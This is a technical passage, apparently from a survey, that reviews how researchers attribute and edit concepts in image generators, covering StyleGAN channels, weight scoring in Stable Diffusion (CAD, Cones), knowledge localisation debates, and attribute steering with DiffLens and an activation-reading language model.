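In the middle layers, activations may be enough to find where a channel acts. Collins, Bala and colleagues (2020), in *Editing in Style*, grouped the positions of a 32×32 layer by the similarity of their activations, and the groups closely matched eyes, noses and mouths. They then scored each channel by its squared activation within a group, so the method needed no backward passes. Across 50,000 faces, edits based on these scores were very localised for eyes and mouths, but nose edits also slightly altered the rest of the face.

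### Channels that one picture does not reveal

Yan and colleagues tried ranking channels by their average gradient over a region in a single picture. From a face with black hair, they found channels for black hair but not for red hair. This may be because, in the formula for the gradient map, the derivative with respect to a scale contains the channel's activation $F_k(q)$ as a factor. When the red-hair channel is almost inactive, its gradient is almost zero, even if the channel could make the hair very red. Differentiating with respect to the activation would avoid this factor, although later layers could still block the effect.

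Averaging over many faces helps, and *StyleSpace Analysis* used 1,000, but its consistency rule may still exclude channels that control rare attributes. For example, a red-hair channel has weak gradients in faces without red hair. Because the threshold does not depend on gradient strength, the mask for those faces may fall anywhere, and the channel could fail the rule even if it controls red hair perfectly.

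Using more faces doesn't solve the other problem of telling one region's channels apart. A ranking for hair mixes colour and shape channels, and an average over the hair ignores any effect those channels have on the face. It is also unclear where to end such a list. For the mouth, the top 200 of 9,088 channels (about 2%) accounted for 40.6% of the total gradient, which is a high concentration but still leaves most of the gradient outside the list.

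Yan and colleagues therefore replaced the region with a classifier's output for one attribute and averaged its gradient over 20 to 50 pictures that have the attribute. They judged each edit by how much it changed the target attribute relative to its average effect on other attributes:

| Attribute | Channel from *StyleSpace Analysis* | Channel from classifier gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 0.53 | 7.31 |
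| Smiling | 2.46 | 8.42 |
| Gender | 1.89 | 4.54 |
| Goatee | 5.49 | 6.20 |
| Black hair | 8.03 | 8.03 |

A ratio below 1 for eyeglasses means the edit changed other attributes more than the glasses. The comparison appears to be with the example-based method from *StyleSpace Analysis*, so it does not directly test the gradient maps. It also somewhat favours classifier gradients, because classifiers are used both to select the channels and to score the edits.

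### Testing the channels in use

The derivative in a gradient map describes a tiny change, whereas an edit has to be large enough to see. Wang and colleagues tested larger changes on 3,000 faces. They took the best single channel from *StyleSpace Analysis* for an attribute and changed it until a classifier's output rose by a fixed amount. For comparison, they tried their own method, which changes a few channels and reshapes their activations to fit the region, and an older method that moves the latent vector from which StyleGAN2 computes all its scales. The table gives the success rate, followed by the share of the squared pixel change that fell inside the target region:

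| Attribute | Single channel | Few channels, reshaped | Whole latent vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangs | 78%, 77% | 97%, 91% | 95%, 69% |
| Bushy eyebrows | 84%, 31% | 93%, 58% | 96%, 5% |
| Black hair | 58%, 78% | 84%, 86% | 93%, 52% |

Editing the single channels changed the image much more locally than editing the latent vector, but it often failed to produce the whole attribute. For eyebrows, more than two thirds of the change fell outside the eyebrows. Small regions are at a disadvantage because even a faint change across the rest of the face adds up. The gains in the middle column come partly from reshaping the activations, so they don't show that the few channels were better chosen.

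Repeating the detection on a related model tests whether its results are stable. In *StyleAlign* (2021), Wu, Nitzan and colleagues trained a face generator further on painted portraits, then independently searched the original and new models for localised channels. Of the original model's 19 eyebrow channels, 15 were also eyebrow channels in the new model. The match was weaker for ears (16 of 41) and hair (10 of 62), but no channel moved from one region to another. Over all eight regions, 96 of 260 channels were matched to the same region in both models. Two random selections of the same sizes from about 6,000 channels would agree on roughly one.

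The total of 260 is far below the 1,871 in *StyleSpace Analysis*, so the number of "local" channels evidently depends on the model and the settings. When the portrait generator was trained further on dogs, some channels shifted to corresponding parts, with 13 hair channels becoming ear channels and 4 clothing channels becoming torso channels. Two face generators trained from different random starting points had far fewer channels in common. A channel's number therefore has no fixed meaning across models, and researchers have to repeat the search for each generator they train from scratch.

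## Scoring single weights in diffusion models

A weight sets the strength of one connection by multiplying a neuron's activation on its way to a neuron in the next layer. A diffusion model uses the same weights at every denoising step, so each weight can have a single score for the whole process. Zeroing a weight also changes the model permanently and for every prompt, which suits researchers who want to remove a concept. In their method, Component Attribution for Diffusion Models (CAD), Nguyen and colleagues score each weight by multiplying it by its gradient. They then edit the model by zeroing weights with extreme scores.

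### From zeroed weights to a gradient

CAD starts from a simple model of what happens when someone zeroes weights. Let $S$ be the target score, and let $m_i$ be 1 if weight $i$ keeps its value and 0 if it becomes zero. The model assumes that each weight adds a fixed amount to the score:

$$S \approx b + \sum_i \alpha_i m_i.$$

The coefficient $\alpha_i$ is the weight's contribution, because zeroing weight $i$ lowers the predicted score by $\alpha_i$.

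Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, estimated such coefficients for image classifiers by zeroing a random 5% or 10% of a network's components at a time and fitting the linear model to the results. The 100,000 runs mentioned earlier were for a network with 22,720 filters, and one with 82,944 components took 200,000. Stable Diffusion 1.4's U-Net has about 860 million weights, and without extra assumptions, a regression needs at least as many runs as coefficients to determine them. Nguyen and colleagues also cite the slow denoising process as an obstacle, but their target scores need only single runs of the network, so the number of weights is the bigger one.

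A gradient supplies all the coefficients at once. If $Z$ is the set of zeroed weights and $\tilde w$ stands for the weights afterward, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$S(w) - S(\tilde w) \approx \sum_{i\in Z} w_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial w_i}.$$

The linear model predicts the same difference as the sum of $\alpha_i$ over $Z$. Matching the two sums term by term gives

$$\alpha_i \approx w_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial w_i}.$$

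With this shortcut, scoring the weights for one object and editing the model took 66 seconds.

A weight's score is the weight times its gradient, just as gradient times activation scores a neuron. It equals the part of the neuron's contribution that passes through that one connection, summed over all positions and noise levels. The scores of all the weights leading out of a neuron therefore add up to the neuron's own gradient times activation. Weight scores also have the same problems as gradient times activation, such as saturation.

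The regression measures a component's average effect when a random 5% or 10% of the network is missing, while the gradient estimates its effect in the intact network. Shah and colleagues included the weight times the gradient among the methods they compared with their own. When they ablated 5% of the filters in a ResNet-50 classifier, their fitted coefficients correlated at 0.65 with the measured effects. The best alternative, ablating each filter alone, reached only 0.34. The gradient approximates the effect of these single ablations, so even a perfect approximation would have predicted the joint effects poorly. CAD zeroes a much smaller share of the network, so interactions between the ablated components should matter less.

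### Two targets for two kinds of weights

Nguyen and colleagues call a weight positive if zeroing it should make the concept less likely to appear, and negative if zeroing it should make the concept more likely. But they look for the two kinds with different target scores, both introduced earlier:

| | To remove a concept | To strengthen a concept |
|---|---|---|
| Target score | Squared distance between the noise predictions for a neutral prompt and for the concept | Negative of the denoising loss |
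| Pictures | Generated by the model | Five real photographs |
| Weights zeroed | Those with the highest positive scores | Those with the most negative scores |

The positive and negative weights are therefore not two ends of one scale. Suppose a weight helps to draw fur whatever the prompt is. It gets a positive score from the denoising loss on photographs of dogs, but a score near zero from the distance, because it affects both predictions in much the same way. (Since CAD treats the neutral prediction as a constant, the weight's actual score may differ from zero.)

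A negative score under the denoising loss means that the model should restore the five photographs better without the weight. The weight may suppress cassette players, or it may just give pictures a warmer tint than those photographs have. To compare the two kinds of weight directly, a researcher would have to rank all the weights by a single target and then zero both ends of the ranking.

### What the check on random weights covers

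Nguyen and colleagues tested the linear estimate 1,000 times, each time zeroing a small random share of Stable Diffusion 1.4's weights. The predicted changes in the target score correlated well with the measured changes.

However, CAD zeroes the highest-scoring weights. Only about one in a thousand randomly sampled weights belongs to the top 0.1%, so the test hardly covers them. The estimate is likely to be less accurate for these weights, because they are often large and may interact. Choosing the highest estimates also favours weights whose contributions the gradient overstates.

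A more direct check would be to zero the top 0.1% of weights together and compare the measured change with the sum of their scores. Repeating this for lower-ranked weights would show where the estimate starts to fail.

### Removing objects and styles

Nguyen and colleagues removed ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. They zeroed at most 0.1% of the weights in each row of the U-Net's feed-forward (MLP) layers. Each row holds the weights into one neuron, so this removes about one weight from a row of 1,280. They then generated 500 pictures per object and labeled them with a ResNet-50 classifier.

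The classifier recognised 93.8% of the pictures of English springers, a breed of dog, before the edit and 1.4% after it. Recognition of the other nine objects fell from 76.4% to 71.9%.

For comparison, they tested two methods, UCE and RECE, that rewrite the cross-attention layers so that the name of the concept leads to something else. Neither method scores weights. The table gives the percentage of pictures that the classifier recognised, averaged over the ten removals:

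| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.4: removed object | Stable Diffusion 1.4: other objects | Stable Diffusion 2.1: removed object | Stable Diffusion 2.1: other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 78.2 | 78.2 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| CAD | 1.8 | 71.2 | 6.0 | 78.9 |
| UCE | 3.3 | 78.9 | 2.5 | 73.0 |
| RECE | 0.1 | 77.8 | 0.7 | 67.9 |

On version 1.4, UCE and RECE preserved the other objects better than CAD in all ten cases, although UCE left about 15% of churches and garbage trucks recognisable. On version 2.1, CAD preserved the other objects better in all ten cases but left 38% of churches recognisable. Nguyen and colleagues had to choose settings for RECE on version 2.1, which may partly explain the reversal.

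CAD's scores are clearly specific to the object, even where CAD does worse than its rivals. Each removal is a control for the others, because if zeroing this many high-scoring weights simply damaged the model, removing springers would also have removed churches. The average loss of seven percentage points on version 1.4 suggests that some of the weights contribute to several objects.

The specificity depends on the type of layer. When Nguyen and colleagues zeroed weights in the cross-attention layers instead, recognition of the removed object fell to 25.4% on average, but recognition of the other objects also fell to 42.3%. In the residual parts of the network, the figures were 19.0% and 20.9%, so the edit damaged the removed object and the others about equally.

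Art styles were harder to separate. For five painters, Nguyen and colleagues used LPIPS, a trained network's measure of how different two pictures look, to compare pictures from before and after each edit. Removing Picasso's style changed pictures in that style by 0.258 and pictures in the other four styles by 0.127. For Rembrandt, the changes were 0.320 and 0.152. Removing one style could also affect a similar one, as with Rembrandt and Caravaggio. LPIPS measures any visible change, so an edit that ruins a picture scores at least as well as one that only removes the painter's style.

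### Strengthening objects

Zeroing negative weights made several objects easier to recognise. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, which rarely draws cassette players well, their recognition rate rose from 7.2% to 27.6%, and the rate for chain saws rose from 69.0% to 98.2%. The rates for churches, gas pumps and tench (a kind of fish) ended between 93% and 95%. Rates for other objects fell by at most four percentage points. In version 2.1, the rate for parachutes rose from 63.2% to 96.4%, but the rate for cassette players rose by only three percentage points.

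These gains are too large to be chance, but their cause is less clear. The edit lowers the model's error on five photographs, so it resembles a crude training step that can only keep or remove each weight. The same classifier also selected the photographs and graded the results. Some of the improvement may therefore occur because the new pictures look more like the classifier's training photographs, and not because the negative weights had been suppressing an object.

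Nguyen and colleagues also tried to suppress objects by enlarging negative weights instead of zeroing positive ones. According to the linear model, multiplying a weight by 1.5 should have half the effect of doubling it. But average recognition of the targeted objects stayed at 78.3% with a factor of 1.5 and fell to 3.5% when the weights were doubled. Tripling the weights cut it to 0.2% but also reduced recognition of the other objects to 35.8%.

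A classifier's label changes only when a picture crosses a threshold, so the target score could still have changed linearly. Even so, a weight's score poorly predicts how large an edit must be before anyone sees a difference.

### Cones: adding a subject by switching weights off

In *Cones*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) had earlier used almost the same product of weight and gradient to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw a particular subject, such as one specific cat, from a few photographs. They searched the key and value parts of the attention layers for what they call concept neurons, which are single weights rather than neurons in the usual sense.

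The search uses a concept-implanting loss with two terms:

$$L = L_{\text{subject}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{class}}.$$

The first term is the model's error in restoring the photographs when the prompt contains a made-up name for the cat. The second is its error on pictures of other cats, which makes training less likely to reduce the model's ability to generate cats in general. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

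If a weight $\theta$ shrinks to $\alpha\theta$, with $\alpha$ slightly below 1, the loss becomes

$$L(\alpha\theta) \approx L(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\theta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}.$$

Shrinking the weight therefore lowers the loss if $\theta\,\partial L/\partial\theta$ is positive, and this is the test for a concept neuron. The approximation holds only for small changes, so Liu and colleagues shrink the weights gradually, recompute the gradient at each step, and add up the products. They set a weight to zero if its total exceeds a threshold. In practice, they train a multiplier for every weight over 1,000 steps and zero the weights whose multipliers have fallen far enough. Cones is therefore closer to training than to attribution from a single backward pass.

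For a single subject, the method selected about 1.3% of the weights in the attention layers. Switching them off made the subject appear in new scenes described by the prompt. Training them to new values instead produced similar pictures, so the choice of weights evidently mattered more than their exact values.

Liu and colleagues also combined the sets. When they switched off the weights for a cat and those for a wooden pot together, the model drew both in one picture. After searching further within the combined sets, they could include up to four subjects in a picture, and the results matched the prompts and photographs better than those of three other methods.

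Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to the small overlap between the sets. The cat and the pot shared only 2.42% of their weights in the layer they show. But small sets rarely overlap much. Two random selections of 1.3% each would share about 0.7% of their combined weights, so the observed overlap is small but probably larger than chance.

Ablating tree channels in a GAN removes trees, whereas switching off the concept neurons identified in Cones makes the subject, in this case a particular cat, appear. The model had presumably never seen that cat, so it can't have stored the cat in those weights. The weights are better described as hindering the model's ability to draw it.

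The weights that Cones selects are therefore closely related to CAD's negative weights. When CAD is used to strengthen a concept, its target is the negative of a denoising loss, so removing a weight with a negative score should lower the loss. Cones uses the same criterion. It had already selected weights by this sign, in other layers and with an extra term in the loss, when Nguyen and colleagues described their study as the first to show that negative components exist. The two methods differ mainly in purpose, since Cones adds a new subject and CAD strengthens one that the model has already learned.

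### Localized or distributed knowledge

Nguyen and colleagues conclude from the removal experiments that knowledge of a concept is localized in a small number of weights. They present this as a revision of the earlier finding that such knowledge is distributed across Stable Diffusion's U-Net (Basu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023, *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*).

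That finding comes from causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The researchers generate a picture normally, then run the model again with random noise added to the vector for a key part of the prompt, such as "Van Gogh", so that the picture no longer matches the prompt. In a third run, they keep the noise but copy in one layer's activations from the normal run at every denoising step. If the picture matches the prompt again, as measured by CLIP, that layer counts as causal.

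Basu and colleagues tested 70 U-Net layers in this way and found causal layers in many parts of the network, though which layers were causal depended on the attribute. For example, the first self-attention layer could restore a style but not an object, a colour or an action. But in the text encoder, only the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the noised words, could restore the picture.

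The two claims conflict less than they seem to, partly because they are based on different counts. CAD zeroes about one weight per row in every feed-forward layer, so the zeroed weights are few but spread over the whole network. An experiment that copies entire layers can't detect such a pattern, and Basu and colleagues left individual neurons to later work.

The tests also establish different things. Restoring a layer shows that its activations are sufficient to bring the concept back, whereas zeroing weights shows that the model needs them to draw the concept in the usual way. Many layers can be sufficient at once. In the clipped pixel from earlier sections, either neuron alone is enough to light the pixel, so a restoration test would make its brightness look distributed. But if both neurons depended on one earlier weight, zeroing that weight would turn the pixel black, and an ablation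 test would make the brightness look localized.

Later work by largely the same group, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei et al., 2024), supports this reading. They repeated causal tracing on newer models and again found causal layers spread through most U-Nets, though only about 5% of the layers were causal in the larger model SD-XL. In a different test, they gave a neutral prompt ("a painting") to a few neighbouring cross-attention layers and the original prompt ("a house in the style of Van Gogh") to the rest. This removed the style. Human judges confirmed the intended change in 92.58% of their assessments.

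They also zeroed 50 or 100 of the 1,280 neurons in the relevant layers, choosing those whose activations differed most between prompts with and without the style. This weakened the style too, but somewhat reduced picture quality.

How concentrated a concept is also varies by model and by concept. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, ranked the blocks of three diffusion transformers by how much the words for a concept add to the image tokens through attention. They then gave the top-ranked blocks a neutral prompt. In FLUX, landmarks and celebrities disappeared more readily than animals did, which suggests that knowledge of animals is more spread out. The amount of the network involved ranges widely across these studies:

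| Study | Intervention | Parts involved |
|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues (2023) | Restore one layer after adding noise to the prompt | Any one of many layers, depending on the attribute |
| Basu and colleagues (2024) | Give a few cross-attention layers a neutral prompt | For style, 2 of 16 layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3 of 70 in SD-XL |
| Zarei and colleagues | Give the top-ranked blocks a neutral prompt | In the model PixArt-α, 6 to 8 of 28 blocks for Picasso and about 12 for Van Gogh |
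| Nguyen and colleagues | Zero the top-scoring weights | Up to 0.1% of the weights in each feed-forward row |

Removing certain weights can make a concept disappear, but concluding that those weights store the concept is a further step. Researchers have argued over a similar claim about training pictures that a model reproduces almost exactly. *Finding NeMo* (2024) traces such pictures to individual neurons, while *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace* (2024) traces them to one compact group, because different sets of prompts led to very similar neurons.

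In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) dispute this. They found that the methods behind the two studies select inconsistent sets of weights for the same picture. Some disagreement is expected because the methods search different types of layers. But even within one method, the selections for different inputs that led to the same picture overlapped by less than 60% in most layers. After the researchers zeroed the selected weights, other inputs still produced the picture, because the ablation had mainly cut the connection between one prompt and the picture.

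The same question applies to CAD, even though it targets a concept rather than a single picture, because it finds its weights with a particular prompt. Nguyen and colleagues tested their edited models with prompts that an algorithm had optimised to bring the removed object back. These prompts succeeded in 40% to 48% of attempts for churches and in 18% to 22% for tench. CAD resisted them better than several other methods did, which Nguyen and colleagues take as support for localization. But a model that can still draw a church must be using weights that CAD left in place. The zeroed weights are therefore better described as necessary for the usual route from the word "church" to the picture than as the place where the model stores its knowledge of churches.

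## Tracing a visual attribute to features, attention heads and layers in diffusion models

CAD finds the weights involved in generating a church by comparing a prompt that names a church with one that doesn't. But prompts leave many properties of a picture unspecified. For example, "a face of a doctor" doesn't specify gender, so Stable Diffusion can draw a man or a woman from the same prompt. A researcher can still get a target score for such a property by training a second network to predict it from the generator's activations. In DiffLens, the method of Shi and colleagues, this network is a small classifier. The newer Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle uses a language model that answers questions about the picture being generated.

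### DiffLens: a classifier in the middle of the U-Net

Shi and colleagues tested DiffLens on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and on P2, a model that generates faces without a prompt. They placed a sparse autoencoder at the middle block of the U-Net, where the grid is smallest. The autoencoder has 4,096 features for P2 and 5,120 for Stable Diffusion. It keeps the 32 largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalizing large activations during training.

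The target score is the probability that the linear classifier described earlier assigns to a class such as "male". The classifier takes the middle block's activations as input, not the finished image, so the backward pass goes through only the classifier and the autoencoder's decoder.

For an attribute with two classes, this makes the scores easy to work out. Let $w$ be the classifier's weights for "male" against "female", and $d_i$ the direction that feature $i$ adds to the activations. The probability $p$ of "male" changes with the feature's value $s_i$ at the rate $p(1-p)\,(w\cdot d_i)$, so integrated gradients gives

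$$C_i = (s_i - s_i')\,(w\cdot d_i)\;\overline{p(1-p)},$$

where $s_i'$ is the baseline and the bar marks the average along the path. The last factor is the same for every feature. Within one picture and step, a feature's rank therefore depends only on its distance from the baseline and on how well its direction matches the classifier's. The plain gradient times the same distance would give the same ranking. The integral matters only for how much each picture and step counts in the total.

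The formula leaves out what later layers do with a feature, so Shi and colleagues had to change the features and look at the resulting images.

They scored the features on 1,000 generated pictures per attribute and kept the 30 with the highest totals. During generation, they multiply these features by a constant $\beta$ (or add a constant to them) and pass on only the difference:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \sum_{i}(\beta - 1)\,s_i\,d_i.$$

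Because the original activations $h$ stay in place, the autoencoder's reconstruction errors don't affect the picture. For attributes with more than two classes, such as age, the method picks one class at random for each batch of pictures and amplifies that class's features.

### Effects on bias and picture quality

Shi and colleagues measure bias as the distance between the actual shares of the classes and equal shares. P2 started with a gender bias of 0.226, equivalent to a 66:34 split between two classes. DiffLens lowered this to 0.002 over 10,000 pictures. Latent Editing, an earlier method that adds a learned vector to the same layer, reached 0.003 with a slightly better Fréchet Inception Distance (29.85 against 31.93). DiffLens was less successful with the other attributes. It lowered age bias only from 0.592 to 0.401, though this was the best result, and for race it reached 0.447, which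 was worse than Latent Editing's 0.317.

A comparison on P2's gender bias separates the effect of attribution from that of the autoencoder. Each cell gives the imbalance, the Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better for both) and the similarity to the unedited picture, where 1 is the maximum:

| Units changed | Chosen by activation | Chosen by attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Raw neurons | 0.190, 34.27, 0.81 | 0.072, 41.68, 0.86 |
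| Autoencoder features | 0.303, 32.70, 0.94 | 0.002, 31.93, 0.95 |

Attribution found better units for controlling gender in both rows. Editing the most active features even made the imbalance worse than in the unedited model. Editing features damaged the rest of the picture less than editing neurons did, which fits the idea that a single neuron contributes to several concepts. The comparison has no control with random features, but the most active ones are a reasonable substitute because changing them at least has a visible effect. The exact number of features hardly matters, since editing the top 10 lowered the imbalance to 0.003.

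For Stable Diffusion, later studies provide additional comparisons. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, shift the activations after selected self-attention layers. d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026), in *Debias Anything*, steer each batch with sentences that describe the classes, so they need no labelled pictures. The table gives the imbalance followed by the Fréchet Inception Distance, for pictures of doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists:

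| Method | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.564, 120.1 | 0.752, 120.1 | 0.558, 120.1 |
| Latent Editing | 0.408, 166.1 | 0.682, 200.9 | 0.524, 153.1 |
| Guidance by a classifier (H-Distribution) | 0.222, 151.7 | 0.506, 147.7 | 0.544, 126.9 |
| Learned concept vectors (Latent Direction) | 0.305, 129.4 | 0.052, 113.8 | 0.175, 128.3 |
| Fine-tuning the model | 0.050, 161.5 | 0.746, 161.5 | 0.198, 161.5 |
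| DiffLens | 0.046, 112.8 | 0.049, 99.2 | 0.401, 119.9 |
| Self-attention steering | 0.087, 122.1 | 0.133, 114.9 | 0.266, 116.9 |
| Steering by sentences | 0.200, 113.8 | 0.206, 110.6 | 0.195, 114.7 |

DiffLens moved the average gender split across occupations from about 90:10 to 53:47. It has the lowest imbalance for gender and age but is among the weaker methods for race. Shi and colleagues suggest that racial categories are hard to define and measure, and that unbalanced training data may make the model's features for them unstable. d'Audiffret and colleagues reran the unedited model and reproduced its published values, so at least the baseline is reliable.

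A near-zero imbalance is weaker evidence for the attribution than it looks, because Shi and colleagues set the strength $\beta$ separately for each class (about 1.5 for gender, 3 for "old" and 5 for "Black"). With the right setting, any set of features that moves gender far enough could reach an even split. The quality scores compare 2,000 generated faces with a collection of real photographs, which probably contains a wider range of ages than the unedited model generates. Some of the improvement from 120.1 to 99.2 for age may therefore come from the new mix of ages rather than from better pictures.

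A more informative test is how far the features can shift the model's output before image quality drops. By varying $\beta$, Shi and colleagues changed P2's ratio of men to women from roughly 3:7 to 7:3, while smiles, glasses and backgrounds mostly stayed the same. They could also make the output nearly all men or nearly all women. Latent Editing and H-Distribution worked well near an even split, but their image quality dropped at more lopsided ratios. DiffLens also loses quality under strong edits, but more slowly.

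### Where to put the reader

Shi and colleagues used the middle block partly so that they could compare their method fairly with earlier ones that use it. Zaleska and colleagues trained a linear classifier after every attention layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, at every step, and ranked the layers by how accurately the classifiers predicted an attribute. Accuracy peaked near the middle block, which supports the usual choice of that block. Accuracy was also higher after self-attention, which moves information between parts of the picture, than after cross-attention, which brings in the prompt.

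The difference also appeared in interventions. Shifting the activations after self-attention lowered the gender imbalance to 0.085, but shifting them after cross-attention in the same blocks lowered it only to 0.365. Zaleska and colleagues argue that a prompt that doesn't mention gender gives cross-attention no gender information to pass on, so the gender must develop from the starting noise. This is convincing for "a photo of a person", but less so for "nurse", whose vector may well carry an association with women.

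Intervening on layers with accurate classifiers also works better, though random layers often work too. In the larger model SDXL, Zaleska and colleagues tried to steer 100 pictures of "the USA president" toward Barack Obama. Shifting the 20 best of 70 self-attention layers succeeded in 83 cases, and shifting 20 random layers succeeded in 51. Shifting all 70 succeeded in 91 but changed the rest of the picture far more.

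Zaleska and colleagues also found that the model's activations differ depending on whether the prompt requested a man or the model drew one by default. A linear classifier could tell the two cases apart 62% of the time for men, 71% for women and 89% for younger people, compared with 50% for guessing. This matters for DiffLens because Shi and colleagues trained its Stable Diffusion classifier on prompts such as "a male old Indian person" and then used it on prompts that leave these attributes open. The mismatch may do little harm. When Zaleska and colleagues trained their own classifiers on each kind of prompt, the gender imbalance after steering was almost the same (0.087 and 0.089).

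### A language model that describes the coming picture

A new classifier has to be trained for each attribute. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) replaced the classifier with a language model that can take any question. Their Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle (DAO) adapts a method from *Activation Oracles* (2025), in which one language model answers questions about another's activations.

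The generator is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a diffusion transformer with 24 blocks. A small convolutional network condenses a block's 1,024 image tokens into 64 vectors and inserts them before the question in the input of Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Yamamoto and colleagues trained the two networks together on 500,000 generations and 2.5 million question-answer pairs. The questions cover details that the prompt states as well as details it leaves open, such as the colour of the letter when the prompt is just "capital letter a".

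Separate readers for steps 6, 13 and 21 of the 28 denoising steps each took about nine days to train on one GPU. A reader is less accurate on activations from steps far from the one it was trained on, so studying the whole process would require several readers.

At step 6, the reader correctly answered 67% of the questions about unstated details. A somewhat larger vision-language model, given the predicted clean image from the same step, answered 44% correctly. Without any activations, the reader got 36% by guessing, so about half of its accuracy doesn't depend on the activations. Layout, lighting and viewpoint were already readable at step 6, while colours, textures and clothing became much more readable later. A wrong answer at step 6 can mean either that the activations don't yet contain the information or that the reader fails to extract it.

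A reader that gives good answers may not give useful gradients, because its output, like an image classifier's, might respond most strongly to meaningless patterns. Yamamoto and colleagues tested this by training small additions to the generator's weights to make the reader give a desired answer, such as "a pencil sketch". If the gradient pointed toward meaningless patterns, the reader's answer would change but the picture wouldn't. Under the tightest limit on how much the pictures could change overall, an average of 41% gained the desired attribute across eight attributes, according to a separate judging model. The same procedure with the vision-language model reached 16%.

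### Scoring a red door against a blue one

To find the components behind a door's colour, Yamamoto and colleagues generate two pictures from the same noise, one with "red door" in the prompt and one with "blue door". They ask the reader about the colour in each case and use its two answers to define the target score:

$$M = \ell(\text{red}\mid H) - \ell(\text{blue}\mid H).$$

Here $H$ stands for the activations after block 20 at step 6, and $\ell$ is the average log-likelihood per token that the reader assigns to an answer. Suppose that in the red-door run "red" gets −0.2 and "blue" gets −2.2, so that $M = 2.0$. In the blue-door run, "red" gets −2.0 and "blue" gets −0.4, so $M = -1.6$. (These numbers and those below are invented.) The two runs differ by 3.6, and the method estimates how much of this difference each component accounts for:

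$$C_c = \frac{(w_c^{\text{red}} - w_c^{\text{blue}})\cdot \bar g_c}{M^{\text{red}} - M^{\text{blue}}}.$$

The vector $w_c$ is what component $c$ adds to the image tokens. The vector $\bar g_c$ is the gradient of $M$ with respect to that output, averaged over 32 blends of the two runs' inputs, as in the variant of attribution patching by Hanna and colleagues. For example, if an attention head adds $(3, 1)$ in the red run and $(1, 1)$ in the blue run, its outputs differ by $(2, 0)$. With an average gradient of $(0.45, 0.9)$, the dot product is 0.9, and the head's score is 0.9 / 3.6 = 0.25. The second coordinate has the larger gradient but contributes nothing to the score, because the head adds the same amount to it in both runs.

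This avoids backpropagating through the 22 remaining denoising steps. Applying the vision-language model to the predicted clean image also avoids them, but at step 6 that image is still blurry.

Yamamoto and colleagues scored 1,375 components in blocks 0 to 20. Most are attention heads, with separate scores for what a head takes from image tokens and from text tokens. They treat the attention weights as fixed when they split a head's output this way. Each MLP is a single component, so the method can identify an important MLP but not any of its thousands of neurons. The reader takes its input after block 20, so the last three blocks have no scores.

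The blended inputs include both the prompt and the noisy latent. By step 6, the latents of the two runs already differ, so some components may score highly for passing on a colour set several steps earlier. The scores don't show which components introduce the colour and which pass it on.

### Swapping components between two pictures

Yamamoto and colleagues then tested the ranking on the generator. They generated the red-door picture again but replaced the outputs of the top-scoring components with those from the blue-door run, at all 28 steps and in both runs of classifier-free guidance. A separate language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged whether the door in the picture was red or blue. They counted a swap as successful if the attribute took the new value and the picture wasn't broken.

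They did this for five attributes: door colour, render style, colour saturation, the main subject and whether it is wet. Each attribute had 16 pairs of pictures that had played no part in the scoring, so each percentage in the table rests on 80 pairs:

| Components swapped | Chosen with DAO | Chosen with the vision-language model | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56% | 33% | 8% |
| 8 | 65% | 39% | 9% |
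| 16 | 81% | 59% | 9% |
| 32 | 86% | 60% | 13% |

With 80 pairs, each rate could easily be off by ten percentage points, but the gap between DAO and random choice is far too large to be due to chance. Each random component was the same type (MLP or attention head) as the DAO component it replaced.

DAO's lead over the vision-language model is less uniform. With 32 components, the lead comes mostly from render style, where DAO succeeded in 14 of 16 pairs and the vision-language model in 2. For door colour, both succeeded in 14. A blurry preview evidently shows a door's colour well enough to find the right components, but it may not show whether the picture will be an oil painting or a watercolour.

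### Shared and specific components

The MLPs in the early blocks, especially the one in block 0, scored highly for every attribute at all three steps. The other top components varied by attribute. For door colour, block 14 had the largest share of the total positive score at every step. For render style and saturation, block 0 overtook block 14 by step 21. The scores for the main subject and wetness were spread more widely.

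The early MLPs process the latent before most of the network does, so they may matter for anything that the latent already contains. This would explain why they rank highly everywhere, but it would also mean that the ranking might not find anything specific to an attribute. Yamamoto and colleagues tested this by training small additions to eight components at a time. With the top eight for the desired attribute, 34% of pictures changed as intended, compared with 17% with the top eight for the main subject and 8% with eight random components. Each figure is an average over four attributes, with 200 pictures per attribute. The target components did best for all four attributes, although they made the subject wet in only 12% of pictures. The ranking therefore contains information about the attribute, but components chosen for an unrelated attribute had half the effect.

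As denoising progressed, the heads' contributions from text tokens shrank, and the four highest-scoring components made up a growing share of the total. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that the model relies less on the prompt as the image forms. However, each of the three steps was scored with a different reader, so some of the change could reflect differences in what the readers learned.

### What a reader adds and what it misses

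Both methods explain a reader's output, which can differ from what the generator draws, partly because the reader may rely on clues that only correlate with the attribute. Shi and colleagues inspected DiffLens's features by hand and found some for short hair and moustaches, but also one for faces seen from the side. This feature came up for both gender and age because the model often draws older men in that pose. It helps the classifier recognise a man, even though pose doesn't determine gender. Similarly, a language model might infer that a street is wet because people are holding umbrellas, and wetness would then be attributed to the components that draw umbrellas.

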